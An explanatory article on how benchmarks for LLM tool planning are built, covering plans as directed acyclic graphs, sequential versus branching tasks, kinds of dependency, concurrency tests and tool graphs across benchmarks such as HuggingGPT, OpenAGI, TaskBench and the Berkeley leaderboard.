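# Benchmarks for LLM tool planning: sequential and non-sequential tasks and how they are built

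## Tools, plans and benchmark items

A tool-planning benchmark uses a set of test problems to measure how well a large language model (LLM) can decide which software tools a request needs, what inputs to give each one, and in what order to run them. An LLM produces only text, but a program around it can sharpen a photograph or book a train if the model writes instructions the program can follow. Some requests need tools to run in sequence, each working on the previous tool's output. Others split into branches that could run at the same time, and much of the design of these benchmarks depends on that difference. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists more than forty benchmarks for work with several tools, all from 2023 or later.

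### Tools and tool calls

A tool is a function, service or model that a language model can call, with stated inputs and outputs. A tool call is one use of a tool with particular input values. In the notation of Xu and colleagues, each tool d has a schema, which gives its name, its description, the constraints on its inputs and the format of what it returns. A call pairs d with a valid set of input values u. Running the call in an environment whose current state is s produces feedback f and a new state s′:

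Exec(d, u; s) → (f, s′)

The feedback may be text, structured data or an error code. The state hardly matters for a captioning model, since captioning a photo changes nothing else, but a tool that books a train is used specifically to change the state.

A call is a short piece of structured text. *ToolSelf* (2026) uses a typical format for an agent, which is an LLM that calls tools in a loop. The model writes something like `{"name": "deblur", "arguments": {"image": "photo.jpg"}}`, the surrounding program runs the tool, and the model reads the response before continuing. The loop stops when the model calls a special tool that ends the task.

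The request "sharpen this blurry photo, then give me a German caption and the names of the objects in it" needs four tools: one that removes blur, one that writes an English caption for an image, one that translates English into German, and one that detects objects and returns their names. Real benchmarks contain very similar tasks. *OpenAGI* (Ge, Hua and colleagues, 2023) lists the two halves of this request as separate items. Going from a blurry image to a German caption takes three models, and going from a blurry image to English object names takes two. The combined request needs four calls instead of five because both halves can use the same sharpened photo.

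### Plans as graphs

A plan is a set of tool calls and the dependencies among them. A dependency means that one call must finish before another can start. The plan for the photo request has three dependencies, each drawn as an arrow from the earlier call to the later one: "deblur" to "caption", "caption" to "translate", and "deblur" to "detect objects".

Such a drawing is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. A graph is a set of points joined by lines. It is directed if every line is an arrow, and acyclic if no route along the arrows leads back to its start. A plan has to be acyclic to be carried out. If deblurring needed the caption and captioning needed the deblurred photo, neither could begin. In *CATP-LLM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) write a plan as a pair, p = ({t₁, …, tₙ}, {d₁, …, dₘ}), with tools as the points and dependencies as the arrows. The simplest DAG is a chain, in which each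 call depends on the one directly before it and nothing branches.

An order of execution follows the arrows if every call comes after all the calls it depends on. Four calls have 24 possible orders, but only three work for the photo. Deblurring must come first and captioning must come before translation, but detection can come before captioning, between captioning and translation, or after translation. With enough computing power, detection can also run at the same time as captioning or translation.

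Shen, Song and colleagues (2023), in *HuggingGPT*, turn plans of this kind into text that a program can execute. Their system has ChatGPT plan the work and specialist models from the Hugging Face library carry it out. Each entry in a plan has four fields: the kind of task, an id number, the ids of the entries it depends on, and its inputs, with a placeholder wherever an input will come from an earlier entry. The program launches an entry once everything it depends on has finished, and runs entries in parallel where it can. The photo plan comes out roughly like this, with a column added for the outputs:

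| Id | Tool | Input | Output | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | deblur | the user's photo | sharpened photo | nothing |
| 1 | caption | output of 0 | English caption | 0 |
| 2 | translate | output of 1 | German caption | 1 |
| 3 | detect objects | output of 0 | object names | 0 |

The id numbers distinguish between calls to the same tool. Suppose the user wants the object names in German too. The plan then has five calls but still only four tools, because "translate" runs twice, and any later step that uses a translation must identify which one by its id. The notation of Wu and colleagues has a single marker per tool for "takes this tool's output", which leaves no obvious way to tell two calls to the same tool apart.

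Xu and colleagues observe that in benchmarks with branching or nested tool use, models often fail by getting the dependencies wrong, even when each tool would be a sensible choice on its own.

### Planning up front and planning step by step

A model can write the whole table above before running any tool, or it can call the deblurring tool, look at its output, and then decide what to do next.

*ReAct* (2022) is the usual reference for the step-by-step method. It adds language to the model's set of actions, so the model can write out its reasoning between actions that affect the outside world. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025) describes the resulting loop. At each step, the model receives the task and a trace of all earlier thoughts, actions and observations. It then writes the next thought and action, and running that action produces the next observation. The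 same paper describes the main alternative, "plan and execute", in which the model first breaks the task into subtasks t¹, …, tᵐ and then works through them. Each subtask gets its own small ReAct loop, so the two methods are easy to combine.

A step-by-step agent can change course. If the sharpened photo turns out to be grainy, it can add a denoising call that no plan written in advance would have contained. But the model has to reread a growing history at every step, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that it may get stuck in loops. Planning once takes less computation and shows which calls could run in parallel, though one early failure can invalidate every later step. Shen and colleagues, whose HuggingGPT plans up front, did not say which approach is better. They noted that a single wrong prediction can send a step-by-step agent into a loop, and that a plan from a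 single query is not guaranteed to be correct.

When a model calls tools step by step, the run produces a list of calls in the order they happened. If that list is deblur, caption, translate, detect, it looks like a chain, and the order doesn't show that detection never needed the translation. A plan written in advance can state its dependencies, and a grader can check them without running any tools.

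A good written plan is still weak evidence about what an agent will go on to do. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three LLMs write plans and then passed each plan to an ordinary ReAct loop. They counted a plan as kept if the run contained every checkable step in the declared order, even with other actions in between. The share of plans kept ran from 12% (Gemma-4-26B on software repairs) to 68% (DeepSeek-V4 on web tasks). Length made it much worse. On simulated household tasks, agents kept between 36% and 50% of plans with four or five steps, depending on the model, and between 5% and 21% of plans with six or seven. (One of the planning modes in that study has the name "sequential", but there the word means revising the plan after each step. It has nothing to do with whether the plan is a chain.)

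### What a benchmark item contains

An item in a tool-planning benchmark has four parts: a request, a list of available tools, a standard to compare the answer with, and a rule for scoring the comparison. The standard is either a reference plan, which is stored with the item as the correct answer, or an outcome that a program can test.

It is easy to write an ambiguous request because ordinary language leaves out details. The photo request does not say whether the object names should be in German. One reading needs four calls and the other needs five, so a model loses marks for a reasonable answer if it picks the reading the builder did not intend. Ge and colleagues avoid this by naming the language in each request, but this produces sentences that no user would type.

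A tool list can give an LLM too little information. Ge and colleagues gave LLMs the same tasks under three prompts. GPT-4 averaged 0.24 on their 0-to-1 scale with the request alone, 0.33 when the prompt also named the available models, and 0.37 when it also described each one. GPT-3.5 fell from 0.15 to 0.07 with names alone, then rose to 0.19 with descriptions. These are 2023 models and the absolute scores are long out of date, but part of what looks like planning ability still comes from the quality of the tool list. A list can also give too much information. In the prompts of Wu and colleagues, the entry for object detection names the four tools whose output it accepts. Deblurring is one of them, so the model can see from the prompt that the arrow from deblurring to object detection in the photo plan is allowed.

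A reference plan can be wrong, or it can be one of several correct plans. Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 write the reference plans for 3,497 requests. They also had experts write plans for 46 complex requests. Measured against the expert plans, GPT-4's accuracy was 41% for sequential requests and 58% for branching ones. Some of the mismatches may be acceptable alternatives, since they say a branching request can have more than one correct plan shape. Even so, these accuracies are low for the model that wrote most of the reference plans.

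Checking the outcome avoids the problem of multiple correct plans. Ge and colleagues run the model's plan and measure how closely the resulting text or image resembles a stored answer. But the result then depends on the tools as well as the plan. They show two valid orderings of the same four image-repair models, one of which leaves visibly more noise and worse colour. An outcome check also doesn't show whether the model succeeded deliberately or by luck. Oota and colleagues raise this objection to agent benchmarks in general. If the photo is only slightly blurred, a plan that skips deblurring may produce the same caption and the same object names. Whether that is a mistake or a sensible way to save a step depends on what the benchmark is for, though here the user did ask for a sharper photo.

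To simplify their evaluation, Shen and colleagues compare only the kinds of task in a plan and ignore the inputs. A plan that sent the original blurry photo to the object detector would lose no points on a score that only matches names, as long as it listed the right four tools. For branching requests, they also have GPT-4 judge the plan, and they acknowledge that it is sometimes wrong.

### From HuggingGPT to MCP

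The division of requests by the shape of their plans dates back to HuggingGPT (March 2023). Shen and colleagues collected requests from annotators and sorted them into three types. A single task needs one call ("Show me a funny image of a cat"), a sequential task needs a sequence of calls, and a graph task breaks down into a DAG. Because a chain is also a DAG, the graph type has to mean a DAG that is not a chain. The types were based on plans written by GPT-4, so an error in a plan could give its request the wrong type. There were 1,450 single requests, 1,917 sequential requests and 130 graph requests (under 4% of the total). The average plan had 1.82 calls.

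*OpenAGI* followed a month later with a more systematic set of tasks. Ge and colleagues define a multi-step task as one that needs several stages, each with its own specialist model. They built such tasks by damaging standard image and text datasets. They blurred images, added noise, removed the colour or lowered the resolution, and they masked words in sentences. The model has to plan the repairs and then the requested task, such as captioning or translation. This gave 185 tasks with 100 data samples each. Nine of them need only one model by the paper's own count, so they don't meet its definition of multi-step.

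The benchmark classes 117 of its tasks as linear and 68 as non-linear. The 68 are exactly the tasks with two inputs, of which 60 pair a damaged image with a question about it and 8 pair a document with a question. The figure of 68 overstates how many tasks need a branching plan, because some tasks with two inputs can be solved by a chain of models. For example, answering an English question about a greyscale photo takes one model to restore the colour and then another to answer. If the question also has a masked word, the plan does branch, because one model can fill in the word while another repairs the photo.

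*TaskBench* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023; published in 2024) kept HuggingGPT's three shapes, calling them node, chain and DAG, and had an LLM write requests to fit plans made in advance. OpenCATP, a dataset that Wu and colleagues released in 2024 and published in 2025, took 87 sequential tasks from *OpenAGI* and added 24 with branching plans. In all four projects, the model writes its plan before any tool runs. Many later benchmarks instead put the model in a working environment and allow long runs. Xu and colleagues cite UltraHorizon, whose runs average more than 400 tool calls, and AppWorld, which checks what has changed in the databases of nine connected apps rather than comparing the calls with a stored list.

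Early benchmark builders described each tool in their own format. In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to language models. An MCP server publishes a list of its tools, each with a name, a description and an input schema, and any compatible program can read the list and call the tools. In 2025 and 2026, benchmark builders began to take their tools from MCP servers, which gave them software that people already use and tool descriptions that weren't written for a benchmark.

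## What makes a task sequential or non-sequential

A task is sequential if a chain of tool calls can solve it, and non-sequential if its plan needs branches, so that at least two calls do not depend on each other. The classification therefore depends on what counts as a dependency. In the photo plan, "translate" must run after "caption" because it needs the English text, but some calls must run after another call even if they don't use its output. A benchmark builder who overlooks this kind of dependency will wrongly treat the two calls as independent.

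### Data, state and time

In a data dependency, one call uses another call's output. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling*, describe the inputs of a call with a formula that, without its indices, reads

a = φ(x, o₁, …, oₘ)

Here a stands for the call's inputs, x is the user's request, o₁ to oₘ are the outputs of earlier calls, and φ turns the request and these outputs into the values the tool needs. For "translate", m is 1 and o₁ is the English caption. The request is not the output of any call, so two calls that both use the user's original photo can still be independent. Wu and colleagues mark inputs that come from the task itself to distinguish them from those that come from another tool.

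In a state dependency, one call changes something that another call relies on. *AgentSkiller* (2026), which generates practice tasks for agents, uses logging in as its standard example. It treats any sensitive operation as dependent on an earlier call that opened a session, even if the operation takes no input from that call.

State dependencies are easy to miss because a tool's list of inputs and outputs doesn't show them. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) deals with this by giving every tool a footprint, a declaration of the resources it reads and writes. In the paper's simulated office, the tool that updates a calendar event reads and writes that event, and the tool that searches the calendar reads all events. If a user moves a meeting and then asks what is on at four o'clock, the search has to wait for the update or it may return the old time.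 If the user instead wants to know the meeting's original time, the search has to finish before the update starts. Kovalenko and Redchych took the idea from compilers, which use similar declarations to work out which parts of a program they can safely move.

A temporal dependency is an order set by a rule or by custom that neither data nor state requires. For example, a rule requires Kovalenko and Redchych's office assistant to read a record before changing it, although the update tool would run without the read. Custom is a weaker reason for an order than a rule, and *AgentSkiller* adds arrows for what shoppers typically do, such as viewing an item before adding it to the cart, only between tools that have no stronger constraint between them.

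If two calls are only customarily made in a certain order, the later one could start without the earlier one, so the order is not a strict dependency. Customary orders are very common. In *ParaAgent*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026) had several LLMs judge how pairs of tools relate in a library of 50,011 tools, which produced 43,087 required dependencies and 104,416 optional orderings. A benchmark builder who treated both kinds as required would have more than three times as many dependencies, and many plans that could branch would look like chains.

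Wu and colleagues mention order dependencies as a possible extension of their notation, but their experiments use only data dependencies. This is reasonable for image tools, since captioning a photo doesn't change it, but it would be a poor choice for calendar or shopping tools, where one call can change the result of a later one.

### Branching, joining, depth and width

A plan branches out where two or more calls depend on the same call, and it joins where one call depends on two or more others. The photo plan branches out after "deblur" and never joins. If the user also wanted a single message containing both the German caption and the object names, the plan would join at the call that writes the message. A plan with no arrows can also be non-sequential. In an example from *SimpleTool* (2026), someone asks a phone to turn on its flashlight and show the nearest bookstore on a map. Neither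 call depends on the other, so the drawing is two unconnected points.

The depth of a plan is the number of calls on the longest path along its arrows. Its width is the size of the largest set of calls in which no call depends on another, even indirectly. The photo plan has width 2 and depth 3, since its longest path runs from "deblur" through "caption" to "translate". A chain of n calls has depth n and width 1, and n independent calls have depth 1 and width n.

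A task has width 1 exactly when it has full depth. If the width is 1, every pair of calls has a fixed order, so the calls form a single line. Each call after the first must depend directly on the one before it, because no other call lies between them to link them indirectly, so the longest route visits every call.

Yue and colleagues schedule the calls in a graph in layers. The agent starts every call that isn't waiting for anything, removes those calls from the graph, and repeats. This gives three layers for the photo: "deblur", then "caption" and "detect objects" together, then "translate". The number of layers always equals the depth, but the largest layer can be smaller than the width. For example, if the user wants the caption in German and French, the two translations share the third layer and detection is in the second with captioning, so no layer has more than two calls. But the width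 is three, because detection doesn't depend on either translation and all three could run at once.

Layers also lose information. *SAP* (2026), a method for generating multi-turn training data, splits the calls of a turn into ordered groups with no dependencies inside a group, and a group's outputs become visible only when the whole group has finished. This works well for running the calls, but readers can't recover the plan's arrows from the groups alone. For example, the three groups for the photo would be the same if "translate" needed the object names as well as the caption.

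### A test for independence

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *PeakBench*, give a formal test for whether two calls may run at the same time. They start with a prerequisite relation R. A pair (u, v) belongs to R if call u must finish before call v can begin, because v depends on u's output or side effect. The transitive closure of R, written R⁺, also contains every pair that is connected by a longer route. The concurrent pairs are those that R⁺ leaves unordered:

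C(R) = { {u, v} : u ≠ v, (u, v) ∉ R⁺ and (v, u) ∉ R⁺ }

In other words, two calls may run at the same time if no route along the arrows leads from either one to the other. The photo plan has four calls and so six pairs:

| Pair | Route between them | Concurrent? |
|---|---|---|
| deblur, caption | direct arrow | no |
| deblur, detect objects | direct arrow | no |
| caption, translate | direct arrow | no |
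| deblur, translate | through caption | no |
| caption, detect objects | none | yes |
| translate, detect objects | none | yes |

The test uses R⁺ because of cases like the fourth row, where no arrow runs directly from "deblur" to "translate". Using only R would wrongly allow them to run concurrently. A plan is non-sequential if it has at least one concurrent pair, and sequential otherwise.

Whether a task is sequential depends on how a benchmark defines a dependency between calls. R. Chen and colleagues count side effects as well as outputs, while Popescu and colleagues count a dependency only where one call's output becomes another's input. A purchase that requires a login but takes no value from it therefore depends on the login under the first definition but not the second, so the same two calls are sequential in one benchmark and concurrent in the other. Chen and colleagues also warn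 that agents sometimes invent dependencies, which makes them run calls one after another unnecessarily.

### Three meanings of "parallel"

People use "parallel" to describe the shape of a plan, how a model issues its calls, and when those calls run. A plan has a parallel shape if it contains a concurrent pair, regardless of how its calls are later issued or run. "Parallel tool calling" usually means that a model writes several calls in a single response. Calls literally run in parallel if they overlap in time.

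These three properties often occur together. The flashlight and map calls are independent, a model can request both in one response, and the phone can run both at once. But each property can occur without the others.

A model can write several calls in one turn even when they must run one after another. Kovalenko and Redchych let a later call refer to the result of an earlier call in the same turn, for example to the id of the first event that a search returned. The model can then write a whole chain in one response, and the program fills in the values as it runs the calls. They also have a stepwise mode with one call per turn, so the same task can take a very different number of turns in the two modes.

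*SimpleTool* has the opposite combination. The benchmark's "parallel" requests are parallel in shape, but the model produces only one call at a time. A request with K independent calls therefore becomes K separate tests, each of which includes the calls already made and expects one more. During training, *SimpleTool* randomly shuffles the earlier calls to teach the model that independent calls have no natural order.

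The number of calls per turn is a weak guide to what a task requires. *E-Bench* (2026) uses the average as a proxy for how well a model can call tools in parallel, and reports 2.06 for Grok-4.5 and 1.80 for Seed-2.1-Pro. This average describes how a model behaves and may indicate how efficient it is, but it would also rise if a model put dependent calls in one response.

An instruction can also change how an agent groups its calls. In *W&D*, Lin, Liew and colleagues (2026) told an agent how many calls to make in each turn while it answered 100 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches. With a limit of 100 turns, the agent averaged 45.7 turns and 66% accuracy at one call per turn, and 23.8 turns and 68% accuracy at three, on the same questions. The calls themselves also differed, because some of the additional ones searched for similar information, which let the agent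 check one result against another. Lin and colleagues call the number of calls per turn "width" and the number of turns "depth". In these terms, the photo plan has width 1 and depth 4 if a model makes its calls one at a time, whereas the graph has width 2 and depth 3 however the model proceeds.

Whether calls overlap in time depends on the program that runs them. Chen and colleagues replayed the same set of plans in a simulator, once with the calls one after another and once with every call starting as soon as its prerequisites allowed. Average completion time fell from 15.19 seconds with calls run one after another to 8.62 seconds with the earlier starts. Starting early also overloaded the simulated machines about twice as badly, by a measure that combines the size and duration of each overload. An operator with little memory to spare might sensibly run a branching plan one call at a time,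 which would not change the plan's branching structure.

### The same words in different benchmarks

Xu and colleagues complain that researchers use terms such as "tool calling" and "orchestration" loosely. The names for plan shapes are no better.

Wu and colleagues use "non-sequential" for plans with several branches that can run concurrently, and they call a task sequential if a sequential plan can solve it. In TaskBench, "DAG" covers every shape that isn't a node or a chain.

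The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard is probably the best-known test of tool calling, but its labels are confusing. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe it in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* as covering "serial and parallel function calls". Popescu and colleagues explain the four main single-turn categories. "Simple" needs one call. "Multiple" also needs one call, but the label refers to the several tools the model has to choose from. "Parallel" needs several independent calls to one tool, such as looking up the weather in Paris and in Rome. "Parallel-Multiple" needs several independent calls and offers several tools.

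None of these four categories contains a dependency, so neither a chain nor the photo plan, which has both branches and dependencies, fits any of them. A model that scores well on "Parallel" can find several separate jobs in one request and fill in the inputs for each, but it may not be able to work out which calls have to wait for the results of others.

The current version of the leaderboard, V4, keeps these categories but gives them little weight. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, a guide to running the benchmark, lists 22 categories. Four have "parallel" in their names: the two described above and a "live" version of each. These four share 20% of the overall score with six categories that need one call. Multi-turn tasks count for 30%, "agentic" tasks (web search and memory) for 40%, and hallucination for 10%. The multi-turn categories differ in whether a function or a parameter is missing and in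 how long the context is. Dependencies may well arise in these longer tasks, but the category names don't indicate which tasks are sequential.

"Nested" means that a later call takes an earlier call's output as an input, as in the benchmark NESTFUL. A nested plan need not be a chain, because the formula of Popescu and colleagues allows a call to use several earlier outputs. If two of those outputs come from independent calls, the plan has a join and a concurrent pair of calls. For example, looking up the populations of two cities and then adding them is nested and non-sequential.

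| Label | Where it appears | Meaning | Any independent calls? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | OpenCATP | a sequential plan can solve the task | no |
| Non-sequential | OpenCATP | the plan has several branches | usually |
| Node | TaskBench | one call | no |
| Chain | TaskBench | calls in a line | no |
| DAG | TaskBench | any other shape | usually |
| Multiple | Berkeley leaderboard | one call, several tools to choose from | no |
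| Parallel | Berkeley leaderboard | several calls to one tool | all of them |
| Parallel-Multiple | Berkeley leaderboard | several calls, several tools to choose from | all of them |
| Nested | NESTFUL | later calls use earlier outputs | sometimes |

### Hard cases

Some requests contain the word "then" although no data passes between the calls. In "caption this photo, then list the objects in it", the speaker may have just thought of the objects second. Neither call affects the other, so the plan is non-sequential. In "Tell my team about the merger, then announce it publicly", both messages would also go out in either order, but the user wants the team to hear first, so the order is a temporal dependency. Chen and colleagues identify prerequisites partly by running calls in different orders and watching for failures such as missing inputs, but this wouldn't reveal the merger dependency because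 neither order fails. Someone has to read the request and decide whether "then" makes the order a requirement, or the benchmark builder has to avoid the word where the order doesn't matter.

When a plan calls one tool twice, its drawing needs a separate point for each call. The photo request with German object names calls "translate" twice. With one point per call, the plan has two branches after "deblur", each ending in its own translation. Any call on one branch can run at the same time as any call on the other, which makes four concurrent pairs. With one point per tool, the two translations merge into a single "translate" that appears to depend on both captioning and detection, although each translation needs only one of them. This leaves only one concurrent pair. The id numbers in HuggingGPT's plans prevent this merging.

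Two calls that write to the same record are harder to classify. For example, a user might ask to move a meeting to four o'clock and rename it "Budget", with a separate update for each change. Neither update needs the other, so either can go first. But if each one reads the whole event, changes one field and writes everything back, running them at the same time could erase one of the changes. Xu and colleagues list such race conditions among the main obstacles to stable systems.

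The two updates can run in either order but not at the same time. A DAG cannot express this, because an arrow that keeps them apart also fixes their order. Strictly by the definition, the plan is non-sequential because neither call depends on the other, but running the calls at the same time is unsafe. If the benchmark builder adds an arrow in an arbitrary direction, the plan becomes a safe chain, but a model that chooses the opposite order loses marks for a correct answer. This problem doesn't arise when both updates change the same field, because the final value then depends on the order and the user must have intended a particular one.

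Footprints would catch this conflict, since both calls write to the same event. They can also flag conflicts that don't exist. Kovalenko and Redchych treat an input that isn't known yet as a wildcard, so if a search still has to find the event to update, that update counts as a possible conflict with an update to any other event.

A chain can have an extra arrow that skips a step. Suppose a tool called "print" adds the English caption to the sharpened photo. It needs the outputs of both "caption" and "deblur", so the plan has arrows from "deblur" to "caption", from "caption" to "print", and from "deblur" straight to "print". The plan is sequential because "deblur" already had to finish before "print" could start, so the third arrow doesn't change R⁺ and there are no concurrent pairs. But two arrows leave "deblur" and two arrive at "print", so a program that assigned labels by counting the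 arrows at each point would label the plan a DAG. The results for "non-sequential" tasks would then include some in which no steps can overlap. The third arrow has to stay in the reference plan, because without it "print" has no photo to print on.

The word "branch" is also confusing when a choice depends on a result, because a plain DAG lists calls that will all take place and can't represent alternatives. Suppose someone asks an agent to check the forecast and then book a museum if it will rain or a boat trip if it won't. The graph has arrows from the forecast to both bookings, so the concurrency test would allow them to run at the same time, even though only one should happen. In either case, the actual run is a chain of two calls.

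Practical systems avoid this by planning only up to the choice. In Kovalenko and Redchych's format, a later call can pick out part of an earlier result but can't compute anything from it, so the model has to end its turn, read the forecast and then write the booking call. Yue and colleagues' agents can start a new round of searching and planning after seeing results, and each round that runs tools has its own DAG. The concurrency test applies within a round and doesn't cover calls that the agent has yet to choose.

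### Does the shape belong to the task or the plan?

Shape is first of all a property of a plan, and checking a plan for concurrent pairs is informative only if every arrow stands for a wait that the task requires. Adding unnecessary waits can turn a branching plan into a chain. For example, if detection has to wait for translation, the photo plan runs in a single line and has no concurrent pairs, but the user gets the same answer.

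This also shows why a task isn't sequential just because its calls can run one after another. Every DAG has at least one valid order, so every task would qualify. Wu and colleagues must mean something narrower. Their prompt for sequential planning asks the model for only a list of tools, with no record of which output goes where. If each tool received the output of the one before it, the list "deblur, caption, translate, detect objects" would give the object detector a German sentence. They give a chain no credit for a missing output, so in their version of the photo task, one model's sequential plan scored zero for half of the answer because it never produced a caption.

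Some tasks can be solved by either a chain or a branching plan. Suppose the user wants an English caption translated into German and French, and the translation tool can handle any pair of languages. The obvious plan is a branching one that translates the English caption into each language independently. A chain would translate the English into German and then the German into French. The French caption would probably be a little worse, but it would still meet the request. If a task counts as sequential whenever a chain can solve it, this task is sequential, even though most people would write the branching plan.

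A task is sequential if at least one correct plan is a chain, and non-sequential only if every correct plan contains a concurrent pair. This makes it much easier to show that a task is sequential. Wu and colleagues made their non-sequential tasks by drawing a branching plan first and then having GPT-4 describe a task that the plan could solve. This is good evidence that the branching plan works, but it doesn't show whether a chain would work too. One of their examples is to clean up a noisy image and identify the object in it. If one call removes the noise and the next identifies the object, the two calls form a chain, and the program only has to return the intermediate image along with the name. The task therefore doesn't obviously need two branches, even though it has two outputs.

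Whether a task is sequential also depends on which tools are available. Kovalenko and Redchych's simulated office has one tool that looks up a single contact and another that looks up several at once. Finding two people's addresses takes two independent calls with the first tool and one call with the second. Similarly, a vision model that could answer any question in German would reduce the photo task to sharpening the image and asking about it. Every benchmark item comes with its own list of tools, so a builder can decide whether the task is sequential for that list, but the same request may need a different label if the list changes.

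## How a tool graph records which tools can follow which

To produce hundreds of plans, a benchmark builder has to know which tools in the set can work together. Most builders store this as a tool graph, with one point per tool and an arrow from A to B if B can follow A. For TaskBench, Shen and colleagues define the graph as G = (T, D), where T is the set of tools {t₁, …, tₙ} and D is a set of pairs (tₐ, t_b), each meaning that tₐ depends on t_b. The later tool comes first in each pair, so (caption, deblur) is the arrow from "deblur" to "caption".

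An arrow in a tool graph means that one tool could feed or follow another, while an arrow in a plan means that one call must wait for another. For example, "translate" can follow "caption", but it can also translate a sentence that the user typed. Unlike a plan, a tool graph can contain loops. Deblurring can come before or after noise removal, so the graph has arrows in both directions between them. When a builder draws a plan from the graph, each possible connection that the plan uses becomes a required one, so an arrow drawn carelessly becomes a false dependency in the reference plan.

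A graph with at most one arrow between two tools doesn't show whether a tool needs input from all the tools that point to it or from only one. Object detection can take its image from any one of several repair tools, while the "print" tool from the previous section needs both a photo and a caption, but the graph shows several incoming arrows in both cases. *GOAT* (2025), a method for training agents, solves this with arrows of the form (nᵢ, nⱼ, k), meaning that the output of nᵢ can fill the k-th input of nⱼ. The arrows from "deblur" and "caption" to "print" then have different values of k because the two outputs fill different inputs.

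### Matching types and allowing any order

Shen and colleagues built three tool graphs. In the graphs for 23 Hugging Face tools and for 40 multimedia tools, such as file downloaders and video editors, they drew an arrow from one tool to another wherever the first tool's output type matched the second's input type. The third graph covers 40 tools they wrote for daily-life services such as shopping and travel. They considered the dependencies among these tools mainly temporal, so they let any tool follow any other.

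A graph of n tools has room for n(n − 1) arrows between different tools. Dividing the actual number of arrows by this maximum gives the graph's density, or how full it is:

| Tool set | Tools | Arrows | Possible arrows | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 23 | 225 | 506 | 44% |
| Multimedia | 40 | 449 | 1,560 | 29% |
| Daily-life services | 40 | 1,560 | 1,560 | 100% |

The daily-life graph has an arrow from every tool to every other tool, so it could be drawn without reading the tool descriptions and doesn't show which tools depend on which. Allowing any order has some basis, since people can run most errands in any order. But a plan drawn from this graph will contain arrows where the later tool needs neither the earlier tool's output nor any change it makes to the state.

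*UniToolBench* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with tools of this kind. The user wants to order a pizza to an address, then order a taxi to the same address, and finally send a text message saying that the food is ordered and the taxi is on its way. In the natural plan, the two orders are independent and the message follows both, but a builder who relied on an arrow from "order food" to "order taxi" would label the task a chain.

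Nobody can test the daily-life arrows by running the tools, because Shen and colleagues wrote documentation for these services but no working software.

### Type matching on ten tools

The OpenCATP dataset of Wu and colleagues has ten tools, few enough to count the type matches by hand. Four turn an image into another image (deblurring is one), three turn an image into text (such as captioning), and three turn text into text (such as translation). Leaving out arrows from a tool to itself, the matches are:

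| From | To image-to-image (4) | To image-to-text (3) | To text-to-text (3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-to-image (4) | 12 | 12 | 0 | 24 |
| Image-to-text (3) | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Text-to-text (3) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

This gives 39 of 90 possible arrows, or 43%. The count is our own calculation.

The 51 missing arrows are all correctly omitted, because each would give text to a tool that needs an image or an image to a tool that needs text. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 sometimes made this mistake, putting a tool that takes an image after one that returns text, which makes the plan impossible to run. Drawing plans from a type-matched graph prevents this error.

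The 39 remaining arrows vary in usefulness. Sentiment analysis takes text and returns text, so type matching allows an arrow from sentiment analysis to translation, although a label such as "positive" rarely needs translating. The reverse arrow is useful, because translating a review first may help the tool judge its sentiment. One TaskBench item that Shen and colleagues list as faulty uses the first arrow. The user asks for articles about climate change, an analysis of their sentiment, and a translation of any that aren't in English. The reference plan consists of a search, then sentiment analysis, then translation of the sentiment result, so the articles never get translated.

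Type matching works less well when there are fewer types. If all ten tools took and returned text, all 90 possible arrows would pass the type check, and the graph would be as uninformative as the one for daily-life services. Many online services come close to this case because they mostly exchange short strings and numbers.

### False links from matching names

Builders who work with such services often compare the names and descriptions of inputs and outputs as well as their types. *ToolWeave* (Khandelwal, Punnavajhala et al., 2026) describes how this goes wrong. If one tool looks up a hotel and returns its `id`, and another takes an `id` to reserve a restaurant table, a builder's program may link them because the names match. The same can happen with a tool that opens a customer-support ticket and returns a `ticket_id`, and one that takes a `ticket_id` to cancel a cinema booking.

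These links are worse than the pointless translation because, if a restaurant happens to have the same number as the hotel, the call succeeds and books a table at the wrong place. Name matching can also miss real links, for example if one tool returns a `customer_number` and the next requires an `account`.

Khandelwal and colleagues blame superficial links between tools for the shortage of real chains in earlier training data. They compared about 3,200 dialogues from their system, ToolWeave, with as many from each of two earlier systems, ToolDial and their own reimplementation of ToolFlow. In 41% of ToolWeave's turns, a later call used the output of an earlier call in the same turn, while the other two systems had no such turns. ToolWeave also plans dialogues differently, so better links explain only part of this gap.

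### Asking a language model about each pair

A language model can judge from two tools' descriptions whether a link between them makes sense. In *Bridging Tool Dependencies and Domain Knowledge*, Liu, Dong and Zhang give a model the descriptions, inputs and outputs of two tools at a time. If the model finds a dependency, it names the output and input fields involved and gives a reason. A second model call grades the answer, and the model tries again if the answer is rejected. One of their examples links a tool that finds a stock's index code to one that needs the code to report the stock's return.

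They tested this on ToolBench, a large collection of web services with sample queries and plans, and extracted 1,500 dependencies from it as the answer key. Precision is the share of predicted links that are in the key, and recall is the share of the key that the model predicted. GPT-4o had 90.7% precision and 80.5% recall. Claude 4 found more links but also predicted more false ones, with 79.9% precision and 88.1% recall. The small model Qwen3-8B had 83.2% precision and 80.7% recall, well ahead of DeepSeek R1, which had 66.4% precision and 73.2% recall.

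The answer key came from plans for a sample of queries, so a valid link that none of those plans used would count as an error. Liu and colleagues cite the lack of real benchmarks for detecting tool dependencies as a limitation.

Guo and colleagues also ask a model about each pair, but they don't use its written answer. They take the raw scores ℓ that the model gives to "yes" and "no" as its next word, and turn them into a probability:

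P(link) = exp(ℓ_yes / T) / (exp(ℓ_yes / T) + exp(ℓ_no / T))

T is a temperature that makes the probabilities more or less extreme, and the program draws an arrow if P(link) reaches a threshold τ. Guessing which points in a graph have an arrow between them is called link prediction. Unlike a plain yes or no, a probability lets a builder move the threshold or prefer the most likely arrows when creating plans.

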